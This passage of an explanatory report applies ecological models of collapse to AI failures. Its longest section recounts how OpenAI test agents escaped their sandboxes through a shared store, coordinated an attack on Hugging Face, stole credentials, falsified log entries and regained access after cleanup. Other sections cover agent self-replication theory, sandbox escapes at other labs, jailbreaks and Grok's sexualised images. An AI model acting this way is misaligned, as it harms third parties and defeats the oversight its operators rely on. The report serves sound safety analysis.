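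The last column is calculated from the link counts that Passaro and colleagues report, assuming that each agent speaks in proportion to its number of links. It suggests a simple explanation for the medians that counting committed agents would not reveal: the convention falls when those agents say about one word in six, however many of them that takes.

Results varied widely around the medians between models and word pairs. The researchers also used tables of responses from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, that earlier work had collected as the models chose between two words, rather than running live models. Unsurprisingly, a convention needs a critical mass, because a word is useful only if the other agent says it too. A cheat can benefit an agent even if no others cheat, which probably explains why one example is often enough. The 3% figure is therefore not an estimate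 of the share of agents needed to spread a cheat.

### Can the population itself grow?

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a theory of misbehaving agents that obtain computing power without permission and use it to run more agents. Nobody has observed such growth. The theory uses the strong Allee effect from ecology, in which a population that depends on cooperation dies out below a certain size and grows above it.

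If N agents work together on each attempt to add more, the population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here τ is the length of an attempt, p(N) is its chance of success, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost during each attempt, for example because someone shuts them down. An agent lasts 1/μ attempts on average, so R is κp(N)/μ. For agents that work alone, the chance of success does not depend on N, and ten thousand of them have the same R as ten. For agents that collaborate, Crawley and Tanaka assume that

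p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate at a tested size N₀, and β now measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. R is then 0.5 at 16 agents, reaches 1 at about 463, and is about 1.4 at 10,000. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe.

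The figure of 463 is illustrative and very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results on a software-security benchmark and got values between 0.025 and 0.069, each based on only three group sizes. Across those values, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold ranges from about 90 to 1,800 agents. The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents can increase their own number.

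Several assumptions favour growth. The agents share their work efficiently, computing power never runs short, and each success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. The fraction of agents lost also stays the same as the population grows, although a large group may well be easier to detect. When Crawley and Tanaka made teamwork less efficient, the threshold rose to about 1,700. When they capped the group's useful work, the threshold was about 550, but no population could grow if β was below about 0.026. When crowding made large groups less effective, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grew.

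In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission to attack Hugging Face, but this does not show that a population of agents could sustain its own growth. Measuring how p(N) changes with group size would test that more directly. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16.

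## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. This is probably the best-documented case of misbehaviour spreading among agents outside experiments designed to study it, so it is a real-world test of the four stages from ecology: a start, spread within a patch, spread between patches, and feedback with broad-scale forces.

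Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

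### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access. But the agents all installed software from one internal store, Artifactory. They could also leave files there. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also used the store to reach the internet.

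OpenAI's staff saw parts of this several times:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to agents in a hacking test that were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
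| 4–5 July | The store had crashed under heavy use, and agents had gained administrator access to it | They rebuilt the store, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the store's accounts | They stopped the test, and the next day linked it to Hugging Face |

The July responders treated the problem as a break-in to one service. Rebuilding the store erased the messages, but the agents still tended to look for one another. OpenAI had been training new research models while the first board existed, and one of them later drove the attack. Serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during a training run that contributed to that model. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the behaviour.

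The fault had therefore moved from the agents' surroundings into the model, so new copies of the model brought it back to the clean store. By analogy with the lake and the forest, the trained habit was a slow variable, and the responders had reset only the store, which was a fast one.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

The test that resumed on 7 July was ExploitGym, which had also caused the June alert. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

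On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. Late that evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task started what became the main board by asking for help. According to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents had posted after three hours and 76 after six. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The rate at which new agents started posting fell from about 18 an hour in the first three hours to 8 an hour in the next three. If posting had spread like an epidemic, with each newcomer quickly drawing in more than one other, the rate should have risen, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Probably only a limited number were stuck and searching the store at the time. The later increases followed OpenAI's launch of further batches on 10 and 11 July.

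The agent that started the main board also did not know that others had opened a smaller one about five hours earlier. Near-identical agents with similar problems and the same tools were reaching the same idea independently, so what they had in common explains a good part of the board's growth. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at least 94% of them never took part.

The agents' similarity also made it easy for them to pass work on. About ten hours after the main board opened, a newcomer took over the notes of the agent that had founded it. The newcomer had the same task as the founder but a larger computing budget, and it then sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. As with monkeypox, an average can hide the influence of one unusually well-connected case.

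### Who joined the attack, and why

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. They turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other agents' attempts at similar tests. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and posted them to the board.

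Interest was limited until early on 11 July, when the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release private information. Another agent confirmed the result, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

This is much better evidence of spread than the growth of the board. Some agents had been there for two days with the same impossible tasks without attacking Hugging Face, but they joined the attack within hours of one agent's discovery. They had a motive because of the shared driver, and they learned of the target from the message.

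Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had more than one:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test's scorer worked | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
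| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and the last figure may understate how much the agents helped one another. On the board as a whole, agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

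The other agents also made the attack seem acceptable. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had doubts, then went ahead when a peer posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline.

Agents could also restrain each other. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that saw the attack and refused to join. But refusals were rare, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did.

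OpenAI also ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. In later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Those results are preliminary, but they fit the earlier finding that how a firm deploys a model strongly affects whether misbehaviour spreads.

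### Why the attack faded

Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. In under 13 hours, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, so activity had roughly halved before Hugging Face cut off access on the 13th.

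Much of the decline seems to have been accidental. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but they do not know which one. The shutdown was probably not an attempt to stop the attack, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face for another eight days. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue.

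The attack remained dangerous even as the number of agents fell. The remaining agents collected more credentials on 12 July and copied private source code early on 13 July. A responder who tracked only the number of agents would have thought the worst was over.

On 13 July, before the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to the rebuilt store. On 19 July, after the attack had faded, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff then shut down the test and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

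They also found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which was the first strong sign that both companies were investigating the same event. On 17 July, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI systems that read models' written reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

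### Did it spread beyond the second stage?

As well as attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and used someone's account on another service to store files. The harm had therefore spread from one deployment to a platform that many others share.

But no investigator has reported that the misbehaviour spread from OpenAI's agents to other agents, at Hugging Face or anywhere else. A failure enters the third stage when each affected deployment passes it to more than one other on average, and Hugging Face apparently passed it to none. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and that its published software packages were clean.

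The agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached production. Many developers build on models and packages they download from Hugging Face, so if the agents had altered a popular one instead, the harm could have spread to those developers. The agents had little reason to do this because they were looking for information about their own tests, but agents with a different goal might have done it.

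Whether the third stage occurred within OpenAI is harder to judge. The behaviour passed from training runs in May to evaluations in July, and a different model later used what the first agents had left behind. These workloads were separate but connected by a shared store and by training, so the failure did follow links between them. However, the evidence does not show whether each affected workload passed the failure to more than one other.

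There is no sign of the fourth stage, in which reactions to the failure cause further failures. Hugging Face replaced its credentials, and OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes outside pressure on OpenAI to explain what happened. All these reactions made a repeat less likely.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. A victim without such an alternative would have taken longer to understand the attack, which could have given the attackers more time.

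### Where the accounts differ

The main disagreement is about motive. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, and Hugging Face inferred that they had come to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' stronger motive was to learn about the scorer. Most agents already had the data they needed to submit, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so these agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

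OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, but the summary OpenAI published the same day says that many agents kept going because of their beliefs about the scorer. The scorer explanation is probably better because it draws on the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see. But the 100 agents' reasons show that the two motives overlapped.

A general way to satisfy the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, while a solution to one task helps only the agents working on it. This gave agents much more reason to share what they found and to join one another's projects, which helps explain the spread.

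The two companies' accounts of what the agents took are easier to reconcile. Hugging Face said that five datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed. OpenAI's list is longer because it includes Hugging Face's own property, such as four private code repositories and many credentials.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues has some large gaps. OpenAI set its scope, which left out the training in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators therefore could not check OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour arose. They also could not run the research model to see how it would behave in other circumstances.

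They did have records of about 1,300 agents, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But OpenAI had selected most of these records because they came from agents that had used the board. The records therefore cannot show how many other agents noticed the board and ignored it, so they give no reliable estimate of how readily the behaviour spreads.

The records were also too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents under investigation had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records. The falsified entries found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

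OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the findings. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Other developers reported break-ins during tests at about the same time. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during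 testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

These reports contain no evidence that one company's models influenced another's. The incidents more likely had a shared cause: several developers were testing how well capable models could hack, in environments that left a route to the outside world. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's models had a connection they were not supposed to have. Keeping the companies' models apart would not have prevented either incident, but safer test environments might have.

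The timing of the disclosures is weak evidence that the incidents themselves were clustered. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, other companies had a strong reason to search their own records and may have found events they would otherwise have missed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate incident a day earlier, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

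## How do AI failures reach society, and how does society's response reach back?

The attack on Hugging Face harmed companies but did not affect most people. A model's fault reaches the public more easily when the model is part of a service that millions of people use. The reactions of governments and companies can then disrupt models and products unrelated to the original fault. Some researchers also expect AI to harm society without any dramatic event, by slowly weakening things that people depend on.

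### How X amplified Grok's fault

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, and it has a public account on the social network X. Grok began offering image editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to remove the clothes. Grok's account often did so and posted the result publicly.

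Interest in Grok's images surged after Musk shared one of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

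The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the total at about three million over 11 days. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. In a random sample of 20,000 images, it found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. With a count that small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither total shows how many of the people pictured had consented, but the scale was new either way. One of the largest earlier forums for fake sexual images of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak.

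Grok's own account published the altered images, so the path from the model through the platform to the victims is observed. Users may also have copied one another, since each public image showed others what to ask for. This is only an inference, because a new feature and a post by X's owner would have raised the number of requests anyway. X could test for copying by checking whether users who had seen an altered image were more likely to request one than similar users who had not.

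X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. It restricted the feature further on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Grok's account on X then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis, though it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website continued to generate sexual images in private. X had therefore removed much of the amplification but left the model's fault largely in place. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on Grok's platform.

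Virginia and Oregon, which sued Musk's companies on 23 November, argue that the fault was a design choice. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and that the company marketed a "spicy mode". The company replies that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If Virginia is right, a better test of the model would not have prevented the harm, because the developer already knew roughly what the test would show.

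### A nine-day surge and an eleven-month response

Regulators responded much more slowly than the images spread. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, but the larger investigations are still open. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content and reports no finding on them yet. British law also has the same gap that X left. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the law does not cover that form of generation.

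An existing European Union rule should have helped, because it requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their services create for society. Yet none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle is a legal scholar who argues for tougher enforcement, but the omission is a matter of record. It is a clear case of single-scale analysis, because X assessed the platform without the model running on it.

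In May, EU lawmakers then agreed to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) ties the decision to the outrage over Grok. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It applies to every firm that sells such a tool in Europe, not just X. In panarchy's terms, this looks like a mild case of revolt, since a fast event changed a slow institution. The causal link is an inference, though, because sites that undress people in photos existed long before Grok and gave lawmakers a separate reason to act.

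It is unclear how well the ban will work. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the ban's first morning. Most such sites ask users to tick a box confirming consent. Ten sites were tested with an AI-generated photo, to avoid harming a real person. None rejected the photo because of its content, and eight began generating a nude version without payment. One day is too early to judge a law, but these results suggest that a ban needs someone who can check what the sites do with real photos.

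### An order that cut off every customer

A government's response to AI can itself disrupt the AI ecosystem. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that it is difficult to restrict access by nationality alone. Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

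Accounts of the trigger differ. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that affected some of Fable 5's cybersecurity limits. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5, and the White House feared China could gain access.

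On either account, a flaw in a safeguard led to an order about foreigners' access, and Americans lost access too. The disturbance affected more people as it moved down the hierarchy because Anthropic had no quick way to apply the order only to the people it named. The government acted within days of the launch and the company complied within hours, although hierarchy theory treats the top level as slow. An order like this acts as a shared driver because every deployment built on the two models lost them at the same moment, whatever precautions its operator had taken.

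Customers were observed to lose access, but damage to their own products is inferred and was probably modest. Firms had had only days to build on the new models, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would start to restore access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The disruption would have lasted about a day for a firm that could move its work back to an older model in that time, but nearly three weeks for a firm whose agents could do their job only with the newest model. The same order could do far more harm a year after a launch, once many more firms relied on the model.

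This partly resembles the fourth stage of a wildfire, because the reaction hit organisations that had no part in the original fault. It lacks the feedback, however, as there is no sign that the shutdown caused new failures that led to new orders. If the jailbreak was as serious as RANE's account implies, closing it may have justified the disruption.

### A week of outages that looked like a cascade

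Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led the Federal Aviation Administration to ground flights across the country. Many people thought the outages were a single event, perhaps an attack by AI agents. Officials and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

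The explanations that the organisations gave have little in common:

| Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug delayed transactions that involved other banks |
| Microsoft | A months-old bug coincided with more traffic and less server capacity |
| FAA | A flood of network traffic destabilised old equipment |
| United Airlines | An unspecified technology problem |

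These come from *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the flood at the FAA began with a newly installed router at a small radar site in Arkansas, although nobody could yet say whether the router was defective, someone had tampered with it, or a worker had made a mistake.

A cascade did occur inside Microsoft, where recovering servers became overloaded. But this is not evidence of a cascade between companies, for which investigators would need to find a link along which the failure passed from one company to another.

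Chance produces clusters more often than people expect. Walker reports that the outage tracker Downdetector usually counts about five major outages in 30 days, which is 1.17 in an average week. If they strike independently, the probability of three or more in a given week is

1 − e^(−1.17) × (1 + 1.17 + 1.17²/2) ≈ 0.11

so there should be about six such weeks a year. Downdetector counted only three major outages in the whole 30 days that ended with the November cluster. By its definition, then, the week contained at most three, and the month was calmer than usual. What stood out was the number of people affected. Users filed nearly six million problem reports in seven days, the most in a year, because the failures happened to hit services that a great many people use.

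AI may still have contributed by putting many companies under the same pressure. AI models now find old software flaws very quickly, and companies are rushing to patch them before attackers find them too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that fear of hackers was forcing the company to release fixes "instantaneously" instead of testing them as carefully as before. Barmann also cites a reporter who observed that firms used to install patches on weekend nights but now install them midweek, when a mistake affects more people.

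Sources disagree about how much of the November cluster rushed patching explains. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites both a report that attempts to fix flaws found by AI caused most of the failures and a columnist's view that they were probably a "lumpy coincidence". The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed patching for the NSA's outage. But Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, and a router in Arkansas is hard to fit into this explanation. The best reading is that rushed patching caused at least one of the outages and will probably cause more, but the claim that it caused the cluster remains an inference. If it is a strong shared cause, major outages should become more frequent over several months and tend to follow soon after patches. The 30-day count has not risen so far.

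The mistake led people to panic-buy and brought advisers on surviving disasters a larger audience. People who believe their society is in a cascade can start to act as if it were, and in a bank run, acting that way would be enough to cause the cascade.

### Harm that builds up without an event

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the worst outcome, unlike these cases, might not have a specific date. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system abruptly causes a catastrophe, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative kind, lesser harms such as manipulation, security failures, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption interact for years and weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock. Eventually an event that a healthier society would have survived, such as an attack on infrastructure, causes an irreversible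 collapse.

This has the same structure as the budworm model, in which the forest changes slowly until a small push can trigger an outbreak. Here, though, nobody has measured the slow variable or shown that it has a threshold, so the causal link is only proposed. The Grok images and the rushed patches could both contribute to such a decline, but they could equally be separate problems from which society recovers.

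The severity of a gradual harm depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. Suppose public trust in photographs starts at 100 points and deepfakes remove 10 points a year. If new habits and better checking restore half of the missing trust each year, the loss levels off at 20 points. If they restore only 5%, trust reaches zero in the fourteenth year. One objection to accumulative risk is that slow harms leave time for repair. Kasirzadeh's account is therefore more convincing for harms that damage the means of repair, such as courts, journalism or the ability to agree on facts.

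*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different mechanism, which does not need a final shock or even a misaligned model. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with being needed. Competition pushes firms and states to keep replacing people, because those that keep slower, more expensive humans in charge fall behind. These losses of influence also reinforce one another across scales, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the laws that might have protected those workers.

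One objection is that people with faithful AI assistants could see this coming and use them to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument allows for faithful assistants, but good advice does not give a person bargaining power. Another objection is that pensioners produce little and still do well because they vote. This shows that political rights can outlast economic usefulness, at least in a country where most other people still work, but not what would happen if hardly anybody did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) challenge an earlier step in the argument. They expect adoption to take decades even where capabilities improve quickly, and expect much of human work to become the supervision of AI. Capabilities have since improved very fast, but their argument is about how quickly institutions hand over control, so it still depends on evidence about adoption.

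Gradual disempowerment as a whole is also still only a proposal. Parts of it can be measured, such as the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from taxing wages. A long fall in both would make the argument more plausible, but it wouldn't prove that people had lost political influence.

### Are people losing skills?

The best evidence that a slow variable is eroding concerns human skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was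 not randomised, so a change in workload or in the patients may explain part of the fall.

Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

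Both studies measure individuals over short periods, so the effect on people is observed or at least probable, while the effect on society is inferred. Losing a skill matters where people are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes or take over when it stops. It does no harm if nobody needs the skill again, as with navigating by the stars on most voyages.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical failure in an electricity grid. An attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe action. An operator who is tired and short of time accepts it, and other tools reuse the same bad information, which delays recovery. An operator who still had the skill to spot the error could stop the failure at the first step by rejecting the recommendation.

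### Is AI output spoiling the training data?

The other proposed slow variable is the stock of human writing that models learn from. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each new model mainly on the previous model's output. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the text became nonsense. The result drew wide attention as a forecast for the internet.

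It is now better read as a warning about one way of training. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model whose first generation has error e, the error after n generations is

replacing: n × e

adding: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e, which stays below 1.65e

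After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if new data replaces the old, but less than twice the original if the old data is kept. The internet is closer to the second case, since publishing an AI article does not remove old human writing.

The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and classed about half of the recent ones as AI-generated (*More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, 2025). The figure is approximate because detectors make mistakes. By then, the share was no longer rising quickly.

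The effect of AI-generated text on models trained on it depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that, at large data budgets, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style passages that AI had written from scratch did worse, in ways that partly matched the earlier predictions of collapse. Developers who select their data can therefore benefit from AI text, so models will probably not get worse overall. A narrower loss is still plausible, in which rare languages, unusual opinions and obscure facts make up a shrinking share of training data, and average test scores would be slow to show it.

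## Can a collapse be seen coming?

Some systems show warning signs before they fail. As a system nears certain kinds of threshold, it recovers more slowly from small shocks. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and have shown it mathematically and in whole-lake experiments. In ordinary field records, though, the signal has mostly been too weak or ambiguous to rely on. The case for using it with AI rests on inference and a few simulations.

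### Why recovery slows

Let x be the amount by which the algae in a lake are above or below their usual level. Each day some of yesterday's deviation remains, and the weather adds a random push:

x(t+1) = λx(t) + noise

λ is the share of a deviation that remains from one day to the next, so a λ of 0.5 means that half is left after a day. As the lake approaches its threshold, the forces that return it to normal weaken, and λ rises towards 1. Recovery slows in the budworm equation too. In a forest with a tenth of its mature branch area, a small surge of larvae shrinks to about a third of its size in eight months. Just before the low-pest state disappears, the same decline takes about five years.

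After t days a shock has shrunk to λᵗ of its original size, so it reaches 37% (1/e, or roughly a third) after −1/ln λ days. The variance of x, written V, settles at the level where the variance that survives from yesterday and the variance of the new noise, σ², add up to V again:

V = λ²V + σ², and therefore V = σ²/(1 − λ²)

The correlation between each reading and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is simply λ.

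| λ | Variance, as a multiple of the noise's | Steps for a shock to fade to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99.5 |

An observer can therefore see a collapse coming by noticing that the readings vary more and that each one looks more like the last, without knowing how the lake works or where its threshold lies. Variance alone is less reliable, because a stormy summer can double σ², and with it V, while λ stays the same.

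### Warnings in whole lakes

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried to cause a collapse in a lake to see whether warning signals came first. The lake was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. It also held 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 12 more bass in July 2008 and 30 in the summer of 2009, and the bass bred. A neighbouring lake, where bass were already dominant, served as a control because it had the same weather and received no fish. Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, an indicator of the amount of algae, every five minutes.

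In July 2009, the first lake's recovery from small fluctuations slowed almost to a standstill, and at times its variance was much higher than the control's. By about 18 August 2010, more than a year after this warning, the change was complete, and the lake's small fish, zooplankton and algae resembled those of the control.

That lead time is measured to the end of the change, not its beginning, so it gives less warning than it seems to. The food web was already reorganising in July 2009, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have stopped it. The researchers had also made conditions as favourable as possible by applying pressure slowly, sampling rapidly, monitoring a control lake next door and using a computer model of the lake that predicted the signals. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledges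 that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

A later experiment tested whether a warning leaves time to act. A team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia gradually fertilised one lake and stopped when its readings crossed limits set in advance. They kept fertilising a second lake and left a third unfertilised. Algae in the first lake soon fell back to roughly the level in the third, while the second had a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

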